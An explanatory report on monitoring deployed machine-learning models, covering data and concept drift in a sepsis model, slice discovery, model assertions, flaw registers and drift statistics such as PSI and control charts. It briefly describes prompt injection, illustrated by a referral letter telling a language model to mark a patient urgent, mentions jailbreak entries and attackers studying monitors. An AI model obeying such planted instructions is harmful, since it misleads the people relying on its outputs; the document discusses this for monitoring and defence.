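# Monitoring Deployed Machine-Learning Models for Weaknesses, and the Limits of Safety Claims

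## What monitoring tools do and why deployed models need them

Machine-learning monitoring means measuring how a model behaves after an organisation has put it to use. A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from example data instead of from a programmer. Given enough records of past patients or loans, it can estimate which new patient will fall ill or which new borrower will default. A monitor is software that measures a deployed model's inputs, outputs or behaviour and raises an alarm when a measure crosses a threshold. Monitoring also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots, although the things worth measuring differ.

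Models need monitoring after release because earlier testing can miss problems that appear in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most testing happens in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They add that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input. This is mostly a problem with language models; a credit model normally gives the same application the same score. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that nobody can test older predictive models in every situation in advance, and that even subtle changes in a model's surroundings can lower its accuracy.

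### One sepsis model, three kinds of trouble

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, sells hospitals a model that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores patients and alerts staff when a score is high enough. Things can go wrong even after a hospital has tested such a model, found it accurate and switched it on. The Epic model's use at the University of Michigan shows two ways this can happen.

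A weakness, also called a failure mode, is a repeatable condition under which a model gives wrong or harmful outputs. A deployed model may have had a weakness from the start that testing missed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists several examples from medicine. A model that predicted hip fractures relied on particular scanner models and technicians, and surgeons' skin markings affect the accuracy of models that classify skin conditions.

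The sepsis model had broader problems at Michigan. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when researchers there compared its predictions with the records of almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The article links this result to the COVID-19 pandemic, which can't be right, because the hospitalisations took place before it.

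In April 2020 the hospital switched off the model because it was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now just as well mean a viral one.

These two changes are called data drift and concept drift. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during the pandemic, writes it as $P_t(x) \neq P_{t+t'}(x)$, meaning that the probability of seeing a patient with features $x$ differs between time $t$ and some later time. This happens when a ward fills up with older patients. Concept drift is a change in the relation between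 inputs and correct answers, written as $P_t(y|x) \neq P_{t+t'}(y|x)$, meaning that patients with the same features $x$ now have a different chance of the outcome $y$. The change in what a fever indicated is an example. A monitor can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs.

Some people, unlike anyone in the Michigan story, deliberately try to mislead a model. A borrower who does not intend to repay, for example, might learn which answers raise the score a bank's credit model gives and fill in the form to suit. That form is an adversarial input, an input designed to make a model err or misbehave. Language models are vulnerable to a kind called prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions in untrusted text that it should only process as data. If a hospital used a language model to summarise referral letters, a sender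 could add a line telling the model to mark the patient as urgent, and the model might do it.

Drift and manipulation can be hard to tell apart. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented sepsis diagnoses rose measurably when hospitals began receiving different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death. A change like this could alter a model's inputs even if no one meant to fool the model.

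### The monitoring loop

A monitor repeatedly logs a model's inputs and outputs, compares the log with a baseline, and sends an alert if the difference crosses a threshold, after which someone responds. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for the Epic model that can be used to trace these steps in a real case.

The most useful thing to log besides a model's inputs and outputs is the label, meaning the correct answer for each input, because labels let a monitor calculate accuracy directly. For the sepsis model, the label is whether the patient really had sepsis, which doctors may determine only days later. For a loan, it is whether the borrower repaid, which the bank may not know for years. Naveed and colleagues observe that labels are often unavailable while a model is in use, so monitors use substitutes such as shifts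 in the inputs or predictions.

A **baseline** is a record of normal behaviour. In the eight weeks before the 24 hospitals saw their first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day was unusually steady, staying between 9% and 10%. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital models, compared a rolling 14-day window of data with its baseline. A shorter window would react sooner but also pick up more noise. The researchers found data shifts at one hospital when the number of certain blood tests changed, but none when two other hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues give that same upgrade as an example of a change that can disrupt a model. It's hard to guess from a list of changes which ones will shift the data, and this is a decent argument for measuring.

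The share of patients with alerts climbed to 11% in the week that began on day 7 after the first COVID-19 cases, then to 15% and 21% in the next two weeks. A monitor with its threshold at 14% would have fired in the second of these three weeks. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, so a monitor might have warned the hospital a week or so earlier. This estimate relies on hindsight and on an average over 24 hospitals instead of Michigan's own numbers.

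Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate is the share of real failures or attacks that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor checks a model once a day for 200 days, and the model is failing on 10 of them. If the monitor flags 8 of those 10 days, its detection rate is 80%. If it also flags 19 of the 190 good days, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Even at that rate, 19 of the 27 alarms the staff receive are false. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but would probably miss more real failures.

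**Alert and response.** At Michigan, the nurses in effect monitored the model. They reported that it was sending too many alerts, and the hospital acted on their reports. They were right about the workload. Across the 24 hospitals, total alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, however, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the increase may have been warranted. An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, and a person then has to find out what.

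An alarm prevents harm only if it comes in time and someone acts on it. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to assign responsibilities beforehand, with frontline clinicians flagging odd behaviour and a governance committee investigating, then recalibrating the model, retraining it or turning it off. A complaint at NIST's workshops that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly suggests that many organisations have no such plan. Sepsis alerts also depend on someone's response, and Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis early-warning systems had not yet been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes.

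Hospitals with attentive nurses still need monitoring software. The nurses noticed the pandemic's effect because it was sudden and large, but a model can also get worse slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had among patients from 2008–2010. One extra miss in 11 cases is serious, but a doctor who sees a few patients at a time is unlikely to notice it. Software that combines thousands of records could detect it if it receives labels showing which patients developed sepsis.

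### Where the practice came from

Software companies were monitoring their products long before they had machine-learning models. Rao and colleagues trace the practice to DevOps, which joins software development to day-to-day operations and builds automated checks into the whole process. The field was settling on DevOps by 2008. MLOps later applied the approach to machine learning, automatically monitoring models as well as the servers that run them. Companies have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents, which are language-model systems that take actions on their own. Rao and colleagues think the inherited tools cover only a small part of what these newer systems require.

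Banks have their own tradition, called model risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, introduces guidance that three US bank regulators issued in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. It covers the validation and monitoring of models. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI, but it applies broadly to ordinary statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests that banks monitor the performance even of models they consider immaterial, in case those models become important later.

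People from different traditions mean different things by "monitoring". Rao and colleagues sorted comments from three workshops and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories, which they admit overlap. The table applies each category to the sepsis model.

| Category | What it measures | Example for a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of sepsis cases that the model catches this month |
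| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Delays between a blood test and a new score |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often nurses dismiss an alert unread |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Signs that someone has tampered with the inputs |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Use of the model only on patients for whom the rules allow it |
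| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Changes in sepsis care across a whole region |

Functionality and security matter most for claims about safety because they cover models that fail on their own and models that someone causes to fail. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Among the reasons for monitoring that Naveed and colleagues found in their 136 studies, declining performance was the most common, while attacks on security and privacy accounted for 5% or less. A change in the patient population doesn't depend on how the monitor works, but an attacker can study the monitor and try something else, and this difference affects how far a test result can be trusted.

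### The products

Companies sell three main kinds of monitoring tool. One kind, the observability platform, collects logs from running systems, computes measures and sends alerts. Arize is a current example. Its owner, the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, says the platform covers both traditional and generative models. Dynatrace agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million (ITPro, *Dynatrace acquires observability firm Arize in $915m deal*), and Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, confirmed on October 2 that the sale had gone through. Arize's open-source tool, Phoenix, continues under the new owner.

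Model-testing platforms run a model or an agent through prepared cases and score the results, usually before release and again after each update. Galileo, which evaluates agents, is one such platform; Cisco bought it in April 2026, according to TechTarget. Testing and observability are becoming less distinct. ITPro describes engineering teams that use one set of tools to evaluate a model's behaviour and another to monitor the application around it, and Dynatrace bought Arize to sell both kinds together.

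A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example, and vendors often sell guard models as "guardrails" or "AI firewalls". An observability platform might report the next morning that a chatbot received forty suspicious messages, whereas a guard model can block each message as it arrives. It can also block harmless messages, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate apply to it as they do to a drift monitor.

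### Lower risk and safety

A hospital that buys one of these tools might hope for risk reduction, which is a fall in the probability or severity of harm compared with a stated alternative. For example, if a monitor leads the hospital to pause a misfiring model after two weeks instead of four, patients and staff are exposed to bad alerts for half as long. Engineers call the risk that remains the residual risk.

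A safety guarantee is a justified claim that harm will not occur, or will stay below a stated rate, under stated conditions. For example, a guarantee for the sepsis model might state that it will miss no more than 5 in every 100 cases as long as the patients resemble those in the test data, and give a sound argument for believing this. The comparison between two weeks and four doesn't show whether the model meets that limit, or even how many cases it misses when it is working well.

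Vendors, regulators and customers readily infer from "this tool catches problems" that "this system is safe". The available evidence ranges from mathematical proofs and laboratory tests to incident reports and vendors' own claims. How much of it is relevant to whether the tools reduce risk, and could any of it support a guarantee of safety?

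## How weaknesses are found, recorded and tracked

A model can have high overall accuracy but do badly on one group of inputs. Suppose a carmaker tests a pedestrian-detection model on 10,000 labelled images, and the model gets 9,500 right, or 95%. The test set includes 500 night images, and the model gets only 300 of those right, or 60%. The night images are a slice, which is a subset of the data with something in common, and the carmaker can measure the model's accuracy on them separately.

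On the other 9,500 images the model makes 300 mistakes, so its daytime accuracy is 9,200/9,500, or 96.8%. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by size:

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.968 \approx 0.95$$

Night images make up 5% of the test set but 40% of the mistakes. Even so, if an update had cut night accuracy from 96.8% to 60%, overall accuracy would have dropped by less than two points, and someone watching only that figure could easily mistake the drop for noise. The same weakness matters more when conditions change. If night images rise to 20% of what the cameras record in winter, overall accuracy falls to about 89.5%, even though the model's accuracy on day images and on night images hasn't changed.

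A carmaker whose images carry timestamps can find this slice by calculating accuracy for each hour of the day. Finding a slice is much harder when nobody recorded the feature that defines it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so they often make mistakes on patients without one. Those patients may be the ones who most need a diagnosis, and the hospital's data may not show who had a drain.

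### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods search for weak slices that nobody has labelled. Domino is one of them.

Domino first turns each example into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar vectors. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text that can place both in the same space. For example, a photo of a dark street ends up near the words "at night".

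Domino then clusters the vectors, taking into account the correct label and the model's prediction, so a cluster tends to contain one kind of mistake, such as missed pedestrians in dark streets. A setting controls how much the mistakes count relative to the similarity of the pictures. If they count too little, the clusters are just groups of similar pictures, and if they count too much, a cluster may contain errors with nothing else in common. This step needs labels, so a company can run it on a test set or on old logs, but not on recent inputs that haven't been labelled yet.

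Small clusters can look like weaknesses by chance. A model that was 95% accurate on everything would still make three or more mistakes in about 7.5% of random batches of 20 images, so a tool that checked hundreds of small clusters would report dozens of weaknesses that don't exist. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) includes a procedure that returns only clusters with accuracy below one threshold and size above another.

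To describe a cluster, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and picks the phrase nearest the result from a list of thousands. For the carmaker, the subtraction would remove what all pedestrian pictures share, so the nearest phrase might be "night". In tests on ordinary photographs, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

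A person then has to check the result, because the software has deliberately gathered examples that the model got wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model often does fine across all examples of a concept even though it fails on the subset the tool found. If the tool returns 40 failures and labels them "night", someone should collect all the night images, including those the model got right, and measure its performance again. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which tested slice discovery with human users, also treats a cluster's description as a hypothesis to validate.

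Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a model and at least one known weak slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs where the model relied on a misleading cue, as with the chest drains, sorting examples by type of mistake worked better than Domino's clustering.

Later methods try to make the slices easier to understand. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a shift towards tagging every example first ("rain", "crowd") and then grouping by tag. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failure patterns and a second model, which handles both images and text, to check them against regions of the image. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that helper models like these are not connected to the inner workings of the model under test, so their explanations of its failures may be wrong.

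Slice discovery also works on text, at least in one setting. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments. Their software grouped errors that seemed to belong together and asked an annotator to confirm a few. It performed competitively on several slices while using only 2–10% of the available information about which comments belonged to the slice.

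All these methods can only find weaknesses in the data someone gives them. FailureAtlas avoids this limit for image generators by writing new prompts and examining the resulting images. Hospitals can't do the same because they can't generate new patients.

### Model assertions

Some mistakes can be recognised without a label. If a model detects a car in one video frame, misses it in the next and detects it again in the one after, the model has probably made an error. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, proposed checking for such mistakes with model assertions, which are functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score when something is likely to be wrong.

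Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* gives the flicker check in pseudocode. For a car in the current frame, the code checks the previous few frames and raises an error if the car was there, then missing, then there again. The system can log the error for later or act on it immediately, for example by returning control to a human operator.

Kang and colleagues also wrote a rule that flags three heavily overlapping vehicles, and one that compares a car's camera with its LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A rule for heart recordings flags cases where a model switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation. Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 flagged cases per rule and found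 that 88% to 100% were real model mistakes. The model had made some of these mistakes with high confidence, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would have missed them.

The 88–100% figure is precision, the share of alarms that are right. Kang and colleagues did not measure the share of errors that the rules catch, which could be low. The flicker rule can't catch a car that the model misses in every frame, and the rule that compares the camera and LIDAR models can't catch a pedestrian that both miss. The paper's example code for that comparison only counts objects that the LIDAR model found and the camera model didn't, so it would also ignore objects that only the camera model found.

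### Registers and test suites

Having found a weakness, a team needs to write it down in enough detail that someone else can reproduce it and later check whether it has gone. The carmaker's entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry for the pedestrian model |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Pedestrians in night images |
| Affected versions | 3.1 and 3.2, front camera only |
| Severity | High, because a missed pedestrian could lead to a collision |
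| Evidence | 200 mistakes in 500 labelled night images |
| Fix | Version 3.3, retrained with 2,000 more night images |
| Retest | 455 of 500 new night images correct |

The "affected versions" field is harder to fill in than it looks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a problem, but most forms for reporting AI flaws have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

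The register is also used to build a test suite. Each entry provides some inputs and the outputs the model should give, and software reruns them all whenever the model changes, a practice called regression testing. If version 3.4 fails on night images that version 3.3 got right, the carmaker finds out before release. A company that rents a model should also run its suite on a schedule, since the supplier may change the model without telling every customer.

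A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so each test needs repeated runs. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and even twenty runs will miss it about 12% of the time.

A suite of known failures becomes outdated unless someone adds to it. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend keeping logs after deployment so that engineers can study the failures their monitors missed.

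### The public registers

Several organisations publish registers that cover many companies' systems, and they count quite different things.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May 2026 release at about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined, up by half in eight months, and EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 57 case studies. Cunningham (2026), who works at MITRE, attributes new techniques and case studies to a project with industry partners. The growth therefore reflects work on the catalogue, and perhaps also more attacks. ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique, and a technique graded "feasible" has worked in research.

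The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also covers failures that nobody intended. It began with 13 vulnerabilities (recurring failure modes) and 5 reports (single documented occurrences). In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced that this year's relaunch added 277 reports but no vulnerabilities, because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The relaunch also narrowed the scope to general-purpose AI, such as language models and the software around them, so Michigan's sepsis model would no longer qualify.

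Security teams have a much older system, in which CVE gives a number to each publicly known security flaw in a particular product and CWE classifies flaws by type. The number of CVEs that involve AI depends on the definition. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a security vendor's report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 "AI-related" CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from 2024. Fluency Security, another vendor, searched for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and called the number of AI-specific ones "relatively small". The carmaker's night-time weakness would not get a CVE number because it isn't a security flaw.

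Incident databases record real-world harm and near-harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, bringing its numbering to 1,618. Scams, political influence operations and sexual imagery make up 64 of the 148, and in most of those 64 the AI did what its user wanted. These cases are evidence of harm, but few show the kind of weakness a monitor looks for.

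The OECD's *AIM*, which compiles its list automatically from news coverage, had about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, roughly eleven times as many. It defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm, and its software applies that definition broadly. It lists a UN official's speech about AI risk as a hazard, and it has two entries for a single day in September when the heads of AI companies called for slower development. The total is therefore not a suitable measure of how often deployed models fail.

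### Why retraining differs from a patch

Many entries in AVID's *Database* are ordinary software bugs. One is a path traversal flaw in DB-GPT, an open-source AI tool, that could let someone access files outside the folder they were supposed to use. A programmer can find and correct the code that handles file paths, and a correct patch removes the defect for every file name an attacker might try. Patches sometimes fail, but there is a specific piece of code to inspect.

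The pedestrian model's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that training adjusts together, so no separate piece of code handles night-time. Retraining adjusts these numbers again until the model does better on the examples it gets. The model may learn what pedestrians look like in the dark, or only learn those particular pictures. Rerunning the 200 recorded failures can't show which happened, so the retest in the table uses 500 new images. Retraining can also make the model worse at something else, so the carmaker should run the rest of the suite too.

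Kang and colleagues' results on retraining are encouraging but not conclusive. They retrained a vehicle detector on 1,000 video frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, after software had automatically corrected the outputs. On video from a different day, the detector's mean average precision (a standard accuracy measure, out of 100) rose from 34.4 to 49.9, a large gain for no human labelling. But like the carmaker's 95%, this is an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the flicker had gone. Stanford DAWN describes a retrained model that no longer flickered, which is direct evidence, but only for one clip from one traffic camera in Wyoming.

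Weaknesses in language models are hard to count. AVID has more than 60 entries for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions. Their names include "Hex Recipe Book", "Haiku of Love" and "Fortune Cookie Simulator". Each entry could be a separate weakness, or they could all exploit the same few. In that case, a developer who trains a model to refuse the haiku prompt blocks one jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness.

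### Telling the developer

The person who discovers a flaw often doesn't work for the company that can fix it. In software security, the custom is coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed in 2024 to extend this to AI flaws that aren't security holes. Longpre and colleagues build on that proposal and on their own work from 2025. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy, written or not, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The carmaker's weakness is a flaw under this definition.

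OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept reports of weaknesses from outsiders. However, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found them poorly coordinated. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of the OpenAI and Anthropic channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but there is little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to fill in a different form for each company.

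Their answer is the FLARE-AI system, which has one form with six required fields and can send the report to whichever developers, security agencies and databases the reporter chooses. Several of the organisations that helped design it have committed to connecting to it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave this for future work. They consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

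### What a register can't count

A register contains only the weaknesses that people have found and written down, so its length depends on how hard they looked. Atherton explains that the latest batch in the AI Incident Database has a cluster from Kosovo because he noticed some reports about an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, but news reports sometimes use the totals that way. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cites a 50% yearly rise in incident reports from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm has become clearer. That may well be true, but an increase in reporting alone would produce the same rise.

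In AVID, more than 50 consecutive entries concern one model, Kimi K2, because someone ran an automated scanner called garak against it and filed each probe separately. A model that nobody scanned would have no entries, even if it were worse.

An empty register is weak evidence of safety even when someone has searched. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular weakness. Suppose also that a tool would find it 36% of the time, as Domino did in its tests, and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the weakness is there falls only to 39%:

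$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.39$$

A better tool would bring this down further. But the calculation needs a detection rate, and researchers can measure one only for weaknesses they already know about. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that tools like Domino could give people "a false sense of security" while their models fail on slices the tool missed. They advise people to keep running standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data too.

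## How drift is detected and accuracy estimated without labels

The carmaker could measure its model's accuracy at night because people had labelled the images. A bank has to wait much longer to find out whether its predictions were right. Many banks estimate a customer's chance of default with a scorecard, a simple statistical model that adds up points for things like income and past borrowing. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that default usually means missing three payments in a twelve-month cycle, so the bank can compare predictions with outcomes only after a year. Until then, it can check whether its applicants still resemble the people in its training data, or estimate the scorecard's accuracy from the probabilities it produces.

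### The population stability index

The most common check in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides a feature such as income into bins and compares the share of applicants in each bin with the share when it built the model. If $e$ is a bin's baseline share and $a$ is its current share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bins}} (a - e)\,\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

Each term is positive or zero, because $a - e$ and $\ln(a/e)$ always have the same sign. A rise in one bin therefore can't cancel out a fall in another.

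Suppose 50% of applicants had high incomes, 30% middle incomes and 20% low incomes when the bank built its model, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The high-income bin contributes $-0.1 \times \ln 0.8 \approx 0.022$, the middle bin contributes nothing, and the low-income bin contributes $0.1 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.041$, so the PSI is about 0.063.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider these rules of thumb hard to justify statistically.

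The bank's PSI of 0.063 is well below every threshold, although the share of low-income applicants has grown by half. If 2% of high-income borrowers default, 5% of middle-income ones and 10% of low-income ones, the overall default rate will rise from 4.5% to 5.3%, which the bank would probably want to know. However, the scorecard may be as accurate as ever, since a good one would predict the extra defaults. The PSI measures how much the applicants have changed, not how often the model is wrong.

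Other measures can lead to a different decision on the same data. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose one based on effect sizes, which express each change relative to the feature's spread. They suggest treating a value above 0.1 as practically significant. The value for the bank's applicants is 0.15, so this measure would trigger an alert where the PSI would not.

Small bins can also distort the PSI. A bin that grows from 1% of applicants to 5% adds 0.064 by itself, as much as the whole income shift above, and the index becomes infinite if a bin that started empty gains any applicants. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed $\ln 2$ but is less sensitive to real shifts.

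A high PSI also doesn't identify the cause of a shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry. The feature shifts and the scores get worse, but the customers are no more likely to default.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

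The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not need bins. For every possible value of a feature, it takes the share of the baseline data at or below that value, $F_{\text{base}}(x)$, and the same share of the current data, $F_{\text{now}}(x)$. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{now}}(x) - F_{\text{base}}(x)\right|$$

At the bank, 20% of the original applicants had low incomes and 50% had low or middle incomes. Those figures are now 30% and 60%, so $D$ is 0.10. The test only makes sense for features with an order. The PSI can also compare shares for features without one, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch.

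Analysts usually turn $D$ into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the population had not changed, and raise an alarm when it falls below 5%. With large samples, this raises alarms over shifts too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues take a baseline of 100,000 clients, half of them men, and a later sample of 100,000 in which 50.5% are men. The p-value is 0.15%, low enough to reject stability at any usual threshold, but hardly anyone would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. With 1,000 clients in the later sample, the same shift could easily be due to chance. A bank that scores millions of customers a month will find statistically significant drift in almost everything.

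The PSI has the opposite problem when its thresholds are fixed. With ten equal bins and only 100 new applicants, chance alone pushes it above 0.1 more than a third of the time. One solution is to base the threshold on how large the index would get by chance for a given number of applicants and bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework* offers a standard error for this purpose and calls it the first rigorous treatment of the index's uncertainty, but du Pisanie and colleagues had already described an earlier paper in which Yurdakul and Naranjo derived suitable thresholds. With large samples, a test like this again flags shifts too small to matter, so it makes sense to check both whether a shift could be chance and how big it is.

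### Many features, every day

A hospital model might use 200 features. If a monitor tests each one daily with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will raise about ten false alarms a day even if nothing changes. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A feature then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. The correction also makes moderate drift in a single feature harder to detect.

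This corrects for the number of features but not for the number of days. At 5% a day, the hospital could still expect false alarms on up to 18 days a year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several ways of testing a model repeatedly over time. A scheme that ignored the repetition had a false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%, while schemes based on cumulative sums stayed close to it.

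Testing features one at a time can also miss drift that affects all of them slightly, or that changes only how they relate to each other. For example, a hospital's patients might have the same distributions of age and blood pressure as before, even though high blood pressure has become much more common among the young. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) simulated both kinds of drift. In one simulation, each of 100 features moved by 0.03 standard deviations, which would be almost invisible in any single feature. The paper's method compares whole batches of records, largely because comparing every record with every other would take too long. It measures the distance between batches, then uses a t-test to check whether new batches are further from the training data than old ones were.

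Another way to compare all the features together is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than chance on records held out of training, the data has changed.

### Waiting for labels

When labels do arrive, a monitor can track the error rate directly. The usual tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s for factory production. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of its predictions wrong and the monitor checks them in batches of 500. Chance makes the error rate of a batch vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points:

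$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

A typical chart raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, which here is 14%, or 70 wrong predictions. A model that had not changed would cross that line about once in several hundred batches.

A control chart detects a sudden failure quickly but can miss a small, lasting one. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12%, a typical batch of 500 has 60 errors instead of 50, which doesn't trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess over time. After ten such batches, the total is about 100 errors above expected, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20.

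ADWIN, another common method, compares older and newer data within a window. The window grows or shrinks to keep the two statistically consistent, so nobody has to choose a fixed length (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025, *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*).

Because these methods measure actual mistakes, they can detect concept drift even when the inputs look the same. But they can't detect it before the labels arrive. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month, and in January the share of new borrowers who will default rises from 5% to 7%. The bank gets the full results for its January loans the following January. By then it has made 12,000 loans on the old assumptions and can expect about 240 more defaults than it planned for. Early missed payments would give some warning, but they are only a proxy for default.

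Some labels never arrive. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so it can measure the model's error rate only on the people it accepted. If the model starts wrongly rejecting creditworthy applicants, a chart of defaults won't show it.

Companies can pay for labels, for example by having a doctor review a sample of scans. Tan and colleagues point out that this is slow and expensive, and that many of the labels are wasted confirming that the model is fine. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes estimating accuracy without labels and requesting labels only when the estimate becomes too uncertain.

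### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers output a probability as well as an answer. A binary classifier gives each input a probability $p$ that the answer is yes, and normally predicts yes if $p$ is above 0.5. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match reality, so that, for example, 80% of the inputs with $p = 0.8$ really are yes. The chance that a calibrated model is right about one input is $p$ if it predicts yes and $1-p$ if it predicts no, whichever is larger. Its expected accuracy on $n$ inputs is the average:

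$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i)$$

If the model gives four patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, its expected accuracy is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.95)/4 = 81.25\%$. We can calculate this without knowing which patients are ill.

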